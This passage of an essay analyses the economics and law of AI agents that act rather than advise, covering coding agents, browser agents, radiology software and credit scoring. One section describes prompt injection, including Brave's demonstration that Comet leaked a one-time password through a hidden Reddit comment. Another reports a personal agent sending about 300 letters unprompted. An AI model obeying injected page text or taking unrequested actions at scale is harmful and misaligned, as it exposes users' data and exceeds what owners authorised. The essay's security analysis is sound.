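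Programmers may want agents for reasons other than speed. Many in METR's second trial turned down paid work on tasks of their own choosing because they would have had to do some of it without AI. When asked to return, one of the original participants replied, "I really like using AI!" An agent that makes work less tedious benefits the programmer even if the employer sees no extra output, and it may help the employer keep staff.

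Early buyers may also be paying for gains that come later. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output was about 1.5 times its expected level three months after they started using AI, and twice its expected level after nine months. The developers may have learned to use the tools better, which would be a good reason to start early, or the models may have improved, in which case a company could have waited and saved its money. The study could not separate the two explanations, because the company's use of AI grew rapidly at the same time as new models came out. Demirer and colleagues found evidence for better models among the earliest users of Claude Code. These users' gains fell at first and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, which looks more like the effect of a better model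 than of gradual learning.

### What buyers gain

At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI raised output by 46%, it accounted for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, and each of those 14 cost roughly $61. That is less than an hour's pay for many programmers, so the agent is worth its price if an average pull request is worth more than an hour of work. If AI raised output by only 14%, each additional pull request cost about $157. Both estimates exclude the time people spent on reviews and repairs, and the cost of Cursor while the company still used it.

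Demirer and colleagues give the most useful comparison for a buyer who wants finished software. Completion tools increased releases by about 10%, and interactive agents increased them by about 20% over what users produced with the tools they already had. Agents are therefore probably worth more than completion to the average buyer, as the economic argument assumes, but the advantage is much smaller than the growth in code suggests, and for some products it may be close to zero. A seller paid by the token earns the same from a pull request that nobody merges as from one that reaches customers. Buyers choose tools based on the gains they expect, so agents can replace completion well before those gains appear in released software.

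## Chatbots become operators of browsers and computers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only write replies. A traveller who wanted a refund for a cancelled train could get a letter from it, but then had to send the letter and follow up with the railway. By December 2026, paying users of the same app could use an agent that reads their email, fills in forms on websites and, in the US, buys things once they approve the purchase. The general public got useful agents later than programmers did, partly because mistakes outside programming, such as sending the railway the wrong letter, are harder to reverse than a bad edit to code.

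### Outsiders supply the loop

The first well-known agent built on a chat model came from someone with no connection to the model's developer. On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that put an agent loop around OpenAI's models. The user typed a goal, such as comparing waterproof walking shoes and writing a report on them, and the program pursued it with web searches and other commands. It normally waited for the user to approve each command, but a "continuous" mode removed that step.

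Auto-GPT received more than 100,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, but few people got much work out of it. It often repeated the same search or strayed from the goal, and the user paid OpenAI for every attempt.

OpenClaw had better models to work with. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it, under a different name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can use files, email and a browser. The user chooses which developer's model it uses. Some people compared it to Jarvis, the AI assistant in the Iron Man films, according to an AFP report that Malay Mail carried in February 2026. OpenAI hired Steinberger that month to work on personal agents.

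Auto-GPT is mildly reassuring for a developer that wants to sell only predictions. If a model has had little training in using tools, an outsider who runs it in a loop may end up with an agent that hardly anyone keeps using. By the time OpenClaw appeared, though, developers had trained their models to use tools for their own products, such as Claude Code, and anyone who rented those models benefited from that training. To keep its model out of other people's agents, a developer would have to stop renting it out or turn away customers who run it in loops, and those customers could go to a rival.

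OpenClaw also tested, at no cost to OpenAI, whether people would let an agent into their inboxes, and OpenAI could hire Steinberger once the answer was clear. Investors reacted to the wider run of new agents. AFP reported that shares in the software companies Monday.com, Salesforce and Thomson Reuters fell by 30% or more within days. Those falls reflect the competition investors expected rather than customers already lost, and one analyst told AFP that the fear was "way overdone".

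### From a screenshot to a click

The simplest way for an agent to use another company's service is through an API, but many companies don't offer one, or don't offer it to agents. Computer use gets round this by having the model operate the same screen that a person would. Booking a train would go like this:

1. The software takes a screenshot of the railway's website and sends it to the model with the traveller's request.
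2. The model's output names one action, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 410 from the top, where the "Find trains" button is.
3. The software carries out the click as though someone had pressed a mouse button.
4. The software takes another screenshot, which now shows a list of trains, and sends it to the model. The cycle repeats until the booking is finished or the traveller has to step in.

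The model can run on a different machine from the one where the screenshots and clicks happen. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes a court's description of Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate. Other products run the browser in the developer's data centre. This difference became important when Amazon sued Perplexity.

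This method works on almost any website, but it is slow and gives the model many chances to go wrong. If a booking takes 40 steps of five seconds each, the agent needs more than three minutes. Many travellers could make the booking at least as quickly themselves, so the agent saves them time only if they can safely do something else while it works.

### The first products

| Date | Product | What it could do |
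|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Let programmers build software in which Claude looks at a screen, moves the cursor, clicks and types |
| December 2024 | Google's Project Mariner | Operate web pages in the Chrome browser, as a research prototype |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Use a remote browser for subscribers paying $200 a month, and hand back control for passwords and payments |
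| July 2025 | Perplexity's Comet | Log in to a user's shopping accounts and place orders |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Work on its own remote computer, for example to buy ingredients or make a slide deck |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas | Act in the tabs of a browser with ChatGPT built in |

Google extended Mariner in 2025 with a method its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called "teach and repeat". A user shows Mariner how to do a task once, and it learns plans for similar tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the speech in which Pichai described the method.

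The early products were unreliable. OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, consists of 369 tasks on a working computer, such as correcting a spreadsheet, with a program to check the results. People completed about 72% of the tasks. Anthropic reported 14.9% for computer use at its launch, when the model used only screenshots, and OpenAI reported 38.1% for the model behind Operator three months later. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected edition of the test, slightly above the human score on the original.

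A small improvement at each step can produce such a large rise. If a task takes *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *s*, and one failure ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability *s*^*n*. For a 30-step task, overall success rates of 14.9%, 38.1% and 75% correspond to per-step success rates of 93.9%, 96.8% and 99%. These are only rough equivalents, because real agents can notice a wrong click and go back. They help explain why an agent can look impressive in a five-click demonstration and still fail at most longer tasks.

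At a 75% success rate, one task in four still fails. That may be acceptable for a shopping list that somebody checks before paying, but a traveller would rather have a good recommendation than an agent that buys the wrong ticket a quarter of the time. The errors are also harder to catch than those in coding, where a test program often finds them. A wrongly completed tax form may look normal until the tax office finds the mistake.

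### OpenAI rebuilds ChatGPT

In early June 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "superapp" combining agents, coding tools and services from partners such as Booking and Canva. The report drew on more than a dozen current and former employees. A senior employee told the newspaper that "chat is dead", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says "chat is dead" and plans to rebuild ChatGPT*. OpenAI had already merged the teams for ChatGPT, Codex and other products under one executive, Thibault Sottiaux, who said the company was working towards a personal agent for everything in a user's life. As a more modest first step, the web and mobile apps would nudge users towards coding, image generation and partner apps. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly has a major ChatGPT overhaul in store*, expected these changes within weeks.

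The reasons were largely commercial. Executives saw chat as a way to sign people up for paid products, according to ITPro's *‘Chat is dead’*. OpenAI also wanted stronger revenue before a possible share listing and had more than $1 trillion of planned spending to finance. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in start-ups, told the Financial Times that OpenAI had pursued users while Anthropic pursued revenue. She said the two companies were now converging because "investors care more about money than dreams". i-SCOOP's *ChatGPT Work turns OpenAI's chatbot into an autonomous coworker* reports that OpenAI has since filed a confidential draft of its prospectus.

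OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its revenue at over $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion for 2024. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) describes the $20 billion as annual recurring revenue, a run rate that projects current revenue over a full year. Because OpenAI was growing so fast, it would have booked considerably less than that during 2025. Neither figure separates revenue from agents and revenue from chat.

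Under a flat subscription, running an agent adds to OpenAI's costs, so the agent earns money mainly by giving people a reason to subscribe or upgrade. OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, so about one user in twelve pays. If 1% of the other 1.1 billion took the $20 monthly plan to get an agent, OpenAI would gain about $2.6 billion a year. Each existing subscriber who moved from that plan to one costing $100 a month would add $960 a year.

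The redesign came in stages. In April, OpenAI introduced agents for teams that could keep working while their users were offline (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI Introduces Workspace Agents*, 2026). On 9 July it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information across a user's apps and can spend hours turning it into a spreadsheet or a website. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), presented this as moving "beyond answering questions". Only paying customers got it on the web and on phones, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* reports that the desktop app offered it on every plan.

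Dots, which OpenAI launched on 29 September, need even less direction. A dot is an agent that has its own cloud computer and keeps running between conversations. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that dots could reach more than 4,000 apps at launch and work on the owner's laptop with permission. When a dot has no assignment, it looks through the owner's apps for ways to help. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

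A personal dot, one of OpenAI's always-on AI agents, initially required a plan costing at least $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the $20 plan worldwide. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are household chores. A dot might notice that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and request a refund once the owner agrees. The redesigned phone app gives the dot its own tab. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* had also announced agents that operate hospitals' software.

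### How much approval remains

OpenAI kept a human check on some of what a dot does. US subscribers can let a dot shop with ChatGPT Wallet, but they have to authorise each purchase, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple iPhone Duo Owners Get Redesigned ChatGPT App* (2026). When a dot has no assignment and is looking for ways to help, it can read the owner's apps but cannot send messages or change anything. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, adds that owners can require confirmation before other kinds of action.

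Under this kind of selective approval, the user approves a purchase but not the dozens of searches and clicks that led to it. Another program, which OpenAI calls auto-review, checks actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. Because software does this check, it doesn't become a bottleneck. But OpenAI tells users to review important work themselves, because dots "can still make mistakes".

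Choosing which actions need approval is difficult because an action that is harmless once may do harm when repeated. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI змінює ChatGPT на смартфонах* reports that a dot organising an office move sent about 300 letters to removal firms, insurers and building managers on its own initiative. This is a single brief report, and it doesn't explain what permissions the owner had given. If it is accurate, a rule requiring approval only for payments would have missed the problem, but a limit on the number of letters would have caught it with almost no downside.

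ChatGPT still offers chat after the redesign. In its release notes, *ChatGPT Business Catatan Rilis*, OpenAI tells users to choose Chat for quick questions and Work to complete a task from beginning to end. The remark that chat was dead was about where OpenAI expected growth, and the company has no obvious reason to remove a feature that brings in over a billion people a week.

### Meta and the Chinese companies

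Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the US on 8 September 2026, three weeks before Dots. Like Dots, Muse runs on a cloud computer, but most of its uses are free. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta will pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Commission is much easier to collect when an agent completes the purchase. A website that only recommends products can also earn commission, but it gets nothing if the customer forgets about the purchase or finishes it elsewhere.

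A free agent from a company with billions of users puts pressure on every company that charges for one. Asked about Dots at the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Within two months, OpenAI had cut the entry price by 80%. OpenAI may already have planned the cut, so the timing is consistent with the premise about competition between sellers but doesn't prove it.

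Chinese companies made the same change at about the same time. In March 2025 a start-up with Chinese founders released Manus, an agent that works on a cloud computer and drew wide international attention within days. In December 2025 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, put an agent version of its chatbot Doubao on a phone made by ZTE. The agent could tap through other companies' apps to compare prices or order food. Within days users had trouble using it with WeChat and other popular apps, and ByteDance restricted what it could do with those apps.

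Alibaba could build an agent more easily because it owns many of the services an agent would need. In January 2026 it connected its chatbot, Qwen, to its own shopping, payment and travel businesses, so that users could order a meal or book a trip inside the chat. Chinese and American companies face different laws and investors, yet within about two years both groups moved from chatbots that answer questions to ones that carry out tasks. A developer that sold only predictions could therefore lose customers to foreign rivals even if all its domestic competitors agreed not to sell agents.

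### What people ask chatbots to do

*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that laboratories build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. Most of its evidence is announcements by executives, which support the claim about investors better than the claim about users.

The largest study of ChatGPT's users suggests that many of them mainly want answers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used software to classify about a million messages from consumer accounts. In 49% of the messages, people asked for information or advice, and in 40% they asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code. The other 11% included small talk and expressions of feeling. Requests for information and advice were growing faster than requests for finished work.

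Even the 40% is not evidence of demand for agents. Most of the work-related requests in that group were for writing, and a chatbot that drafts an email for someone to send is still a prediction-only product. But the messages were sent before ChatGPT agent was available, so the study does not measure how many people would have chosen an agent if offered a good one. Counting messages also makes agents look less important than they are. Someone might send 12 messages about a sore knee in ten minutes, then one that takes an agent all afternoon to carry out.

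Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, measures delegation more directly. The share of conversations in Claude's app in which the user handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Among businesses using the API, 77% of use was automation, a broader category in which Claude does the task with little human involvement. By November 2025, however, collaboration was again more common than automation in the app, at 52% of conversations compared with 45%.

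The Index's categories don't separate agents from prediction-only products. If someone asks for a complete cover letter and copies the first draft, the Index counts that as automation, although Claude only wrote text. Businesses may also automate a lot of work that involves no actions, such as sorting customer complaints by subject. The 77% is strong evidence that businesses want to take people out of routine steps, but weaker evidence that they want a model to decide what to do next.

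The Information reported that ChatGPT agent, an early browser agent, lost most of its weekly users within months of launch. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) now carries a notice that the post is outdated and directs readers to newer products. The audience for agents was also small by OpenAI's own figures. The company counted more than 5 million weekly users of Codex in July 2026, about 0.4% of the 1.2 billion people it said were using ChatGPT each week in September.

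These figures are evidence against a simple version of the first premise, that buyers want outcomes and not advice. Many questions require no action. Someone who asks why bread dough needs salt wants an explanation, and an agent's ability to act doesn't improve it. A prediction-only chatbot could remain good enough for such users for a long time. But most of them pay nothing, and a seller that depends on subscriptions will design its product for the minority who might pay.

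### Instructions hidden in web pages

When an agent reads a web page, its model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same prompt, and it has no completely reliable way to tell which parts are instructions from the user. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command to the agent in a page. For example, white text on a white background might tell the agent to forward the user's emails to a stranger.

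The browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Comet in August 2025 by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant opened the user's email, found a one-time password and posted it as a reply. A chatbot without tools might have written a misleading summary, but it could not have opened the user's email.

Anthropic published figures that month for its own browser agent, Claude for Chrome. In its tests, deliberate attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. Developers have improved their defences since then, but OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

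How much this should worry a buyer depends on how common the attacks are. Suppose an agent reads 50 pages a day, one page in 100,000 contains an attack, and 11.2% of attacks succeed. The owner then has about a 2% chance of suffering a successful attack each year. If the average loss were $5,000, the expected cost would be about $100 a year, which many people would accept for an agent that saves them an hour a week. But attackers can publish more malicious pages as agents become popular, and if one page in 1,000 contained an attack, the expected cost would rise to around $10,000 a year.

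Requiring approval for purchases helps only partly, because an attacker can steal information without the agent buying anything. Opening a web address can reveal private data if the address contains it. Blocking these leaks means restricting what the agent may read or which sites it may visit, and each restriction removes some of its advantage over a chatbot.

Users also have to trust the company that makes the browser. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) describes a proposed class action filed on 27 November. The plaintiffs allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full addresses of the pages users visited after those users had turned off access to their browsing history. No court has ruled on the claim.

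### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A shop may have good reasons to turn away an agent that its customer is happy with. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts through Comet and ignoring requests to stop. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's reply that Amazon objected because agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site. Amazon said its concern was security. Both motives are plausible, since Amazon earns a great deal from advertising and would have to deal with any customers whose accounts were misused.

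In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Comet's agent from Amazon's site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the judge found that an agent may break computer-access laws by using a website that forbids it, even with the user's permission. If that view had prevailed, any large website could have shut agents out by changing its terms.

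An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, with an opinion by Judge Smith (2026). The federal law against computer hacking applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court considered Comet's assistant a tool, "however advanced". The user's browser had sent the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed the site. Comet's assistant is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it carries out actions as well as suggesting them.

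This reasoning may not protect other agents. Dots and Muse browse from cloud computers that their developers provide, so a court could decide that OpenAI or Meta, not the user, accessed the shop's website. Developers might respond by moving the browsing back to the user's computer, but the agent would be less useful because it would stop whenever the user closed their laptop.

The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied more on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Perplexity asked the trial judge to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's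 own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The argument that the user did the accessing would help little against that claim, because employees are not customers.

*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that by 1 December the judge had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. The case is unresolved, and the March ban is no longer in force.

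Amazon has also acted outside the courts. On 20 September it began blocking Muse from its shop, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

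Amazon does not object to all agents. Since 2025 it has tested a feature called Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. If shops win the right to choose which agents they allow, agents will probably need a shop's permission and perhaps have to pay for it. That would favour large companies with something to offer in return. Small sellers of agents would be in a weaker position than small sellers of advice, whose customers can still buy from any shop themselves.

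## Radiology and credit scoring, where prediction has stayed advisory

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He expected software to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later a radiologist still signs nearly every report. Credit agencies have sold predictions to lenders for longer than that, and officially the lenders still make the decisions. Most of this software has no agent loop, but the economic argument still applies, because a hospital or lender could save the cost of a person's judgement by acting directly on a prediction.

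### What the approved products do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). That is about 13% more than the 1,430 entries at the end of 2025, a count from a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Large scanner manufacturers hold many of the authorisations, including 130 for GE HealthCare and 95 for Siemens Healthineers, according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. These counts are a poor guide to how much hospitals use the software, because a new version of an old product can get its own entry.

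A typical product checks brain scans for signs of bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue. Others outline a lump in the lung and measure it. The radiologist looks at the same images and writes the report, so these are prediction-only products.

The best-known American exception, LumineticsCore, is outside radiology. Authorised by the FDA in 2018, it examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells a clinic whether to refer the patient, without an eye specialist reviewing them. In the trial behind the authorisation, it identified 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease. Clinics use it for patients who might otherwise have had no eye examination, so it often adds a test rather than replacing a specialist's work.

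### X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, goes further. When it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes the report without a radiologist seeing the image, and it sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes it as the first medical imaging product approved by regulators to make a diagnosis by itself, although LumineticsCore was already doing something similar in the US. ChestLink received its European certification in 2022. *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* (Fischer, 2022) reports that the company said the product would automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily reporting.

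A Danish test found much less to automate. Researchers ran ChestLink on about 1,500 X-rays from four hospitals and compared its output with the judgement of specialist radiologists. The specialists considered 429 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink classified 120 of those (28%) as normal with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie. Those 120 were only 7.8% of all the X-rays. That share depends heavily on how many of the patients are healthy. At the same 28% rate, a hospital would need 54% of its X-rays to be normal to reach even the bottom of Oxipit's range, which a department that mostly screens healthy people could manage.

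Plesner and colleagues (2023) also found that ChestLink classed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as normal. It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays by itself and got 10 of them wrong, though only one of the 10 showed something critical. The hospitals' own radiologists had left abnormalities out of their reports on more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays, perhaps partly because doctors don't always write down findings they already know about or consider unimportant.

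The Swedish imaging company Sectra finished buying Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. Oxipit also makes ChestEye, which looks for 75 kinds of finding, so one company now sells hospitals both advice and automatic reports, much as Cursor sells both code completion and agents.

### The cost of a missed cancer

The break-even loss, which is the cost of a check divided by the chance that it prevents an error, helps explain why automation started with normal X-rays. Suppose a radiologist's reading costs $15. If the software alone would miss four cancers in 10,000 X-rays and a radiologist using it would miss two, the break-even loss is $15 ÷ 0.0002, or $75,000. If a missed cancer does $1 million of harm, the reading is well worth its cost.

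If a radiologist would catch only one more cancer in every 100,000 X-rays that the software is almost certain are normal, the break-even loss is $1.5 million, and having a radiologist read them costs more than it saves. Letting the software clear these X-rays alone would cause little trouble with false alarms, because a radiologist would still read every suspicious X-ray before anyone ordered more tests.

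Confirming that the rate is one in 100,000 is difficult. Even if a hospital found no missed cancers, it would need to follow up about 300,000 patients to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that level. The Danish test had 130 X-rays of the relevant kind. A manufacturer can collect more data as hospitals use its product, but a missed cancer may take years to be found, and by then the product has probably changed.

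A hospital may also pay for only a small part of the harm. If most patients never discover the mistake or never sue, a missed cancer might cost the hospital an average of $50,000. It would then save money by dropping the radiologist's check on every X-ray, even those where it was worth far more than $15 to patients. This is a good argument for leaving the decision to a regulator.

### Approval, liability and payment

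Most devices on the FDA's list got there through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since nearly all existing radiology products assist a doctor, another product that does the same is easier to get approved. A company that wants to sell automatic reports needs new evidence and may wait longer for revenue.

PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. As amended in July, the bill prohibited them from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that requires a licence, according to CalMatters. That wording would probably rule out ChestLink, however accurate it became. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, according to the Medical Board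 of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Nurses and doctors know a lot about what can go wrong in a hospital, but they also have jobs to protect. Few groups of travellers or programmers are as well organised to defend a human check.

Liability gives a hospital another reason to keep a radiologist. If a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient can sue the radiologist as well as the hospital. Without a radiologist, the hospital or the software company has to accept the whole risk. The company behind LumineticsCore accepted it and took out malpractice insurance, but a seller of advice can argue that the doctor should have noticed the software's mistake.

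A second California bill, AB 2575, would have weakened that argument. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have stopped companies that developed or deployed the software from escaping liability by blaming a health worker for failing to override it. The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). Sellers therefore still have a financial reason to keep a person in the loop, even when that person does not improve accuracy.

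Radiologists have a legal reason to agree with the software. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the cancer, 79% sided with the patient, compared with 64% when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits may follow up flags that look like false alarms, which costs money and exposes patients to unnecessary tests.

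Payment rules can keep advisory software in use even when it doesn't help. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying extra in 2002 when radiologists used software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms, and most clinics adopted it. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it, and found no improvement on any measure. Radiologists detected 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it. Medicare also pays a fee for a doctor's interpretation of a scan, and a hospital that replaced the doctor with software would lose that fee unless Medicare agreed to pay for the software's report.

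Demand for radiologists has grown in the meantime. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa (2025) reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025 and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. She also cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors and supervising examinations. If software did all the interpretation instantly, a radiologist could do at most about 1.6 times as much work. If scans become quicker and cheaper to read, doctors may also order more of them.

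### Experiments on human checks

None of this shows whether having a radiologist improves the diagnosis. The economist Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They had 180 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various diseases from old chest X-rays. The radiologists saw an AI system's predictions for some cases but not others, and likewise the patient's history. A separate group of experts provided the reference diagnoses.

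The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions raised accuracy when the AI was confident and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists also spent slightly longer on each case when they saw the predictions. Patient histories, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

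Agarwal's team found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own impressions. Radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although the AI had examined the same image and could be misled by the same shadow. The team concluded that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. ChestLink divides the work roughly this way.

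Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar problem in many other kinds of work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pools 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
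| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |

People did considerably better at their tasks with AI advice. But where the AI was better than the people, the two together did worse than the AI alone. This supports the third premise of the economic argument, that human checks add less as AI improves, and suggests that their value can become negative. In freestyle chess the human contribution also shrank, but over many years. Combining people and AI also had a negative effect in decision tasks (−0.27) and a positive one in creative tasks (+0.19), although the positive result could easily be due to chance.

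These averages aren't enough to decide what a hospital should do. The experiments are older than current AI models, and the participants often had little time to get used to the system. A hospital also doesn't know in advance whether the software alone would do better on its patients, and it may prefer a slightly less accurate combination of radiologist and software to a small risk of a serious failure that nobody notices.

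A better design can also help radiologists and AI work well together. In a Swedish trial, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to the usual breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial shows that hospitals can save a great deal of labour while a doctor makes the decision.

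### When a credit score counts as a decision

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a debt, so the software that produces it is a predictor. For small loans, the lender has little reason to pay someone to review the score. Suppose a loan officer's review costs €25 and lowers the default rate from 4% to 3%. The review is then worth its cost only if the lender loses at least €2,500 on each default, which is more than it could lose on a €1,000 loan. A mortgage is large enough to justify a much more expensive review.

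That calculation counts only the lender's losses. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, it loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a home or a job that requires a car. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, addresses this problem by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

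SCHUFA, a German credit agency, thought that Article 22 didn't apply to its scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

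The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court considered it broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, so this was not in dispute.
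3. The decision must significantly affect the person. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would have to but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Businesses could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

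The judgment did not ban credit scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case and, if so, whether one of the exceptions covered it. A score's legal status therefore depends partly on how the buyer uses it. If a lender weighs the score with other evidence, it may be only a prediction, but if the lender nearly always follows it, the score itself is a decision.

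In February 2025 the same court strengthened applicants' right to an explanation. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. This makes automatic scoring more expensive to run but doesn't require a person to make the decision.

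Credit scoring therefore supports the economic argument more than it first appears to. SCHUFA can keep selling only predictions without losing business to competitors because lenders automate the decisions themselves. But a lender that almost always follows the score gives the borrower little more protection than a machine that refuses the loan directly.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

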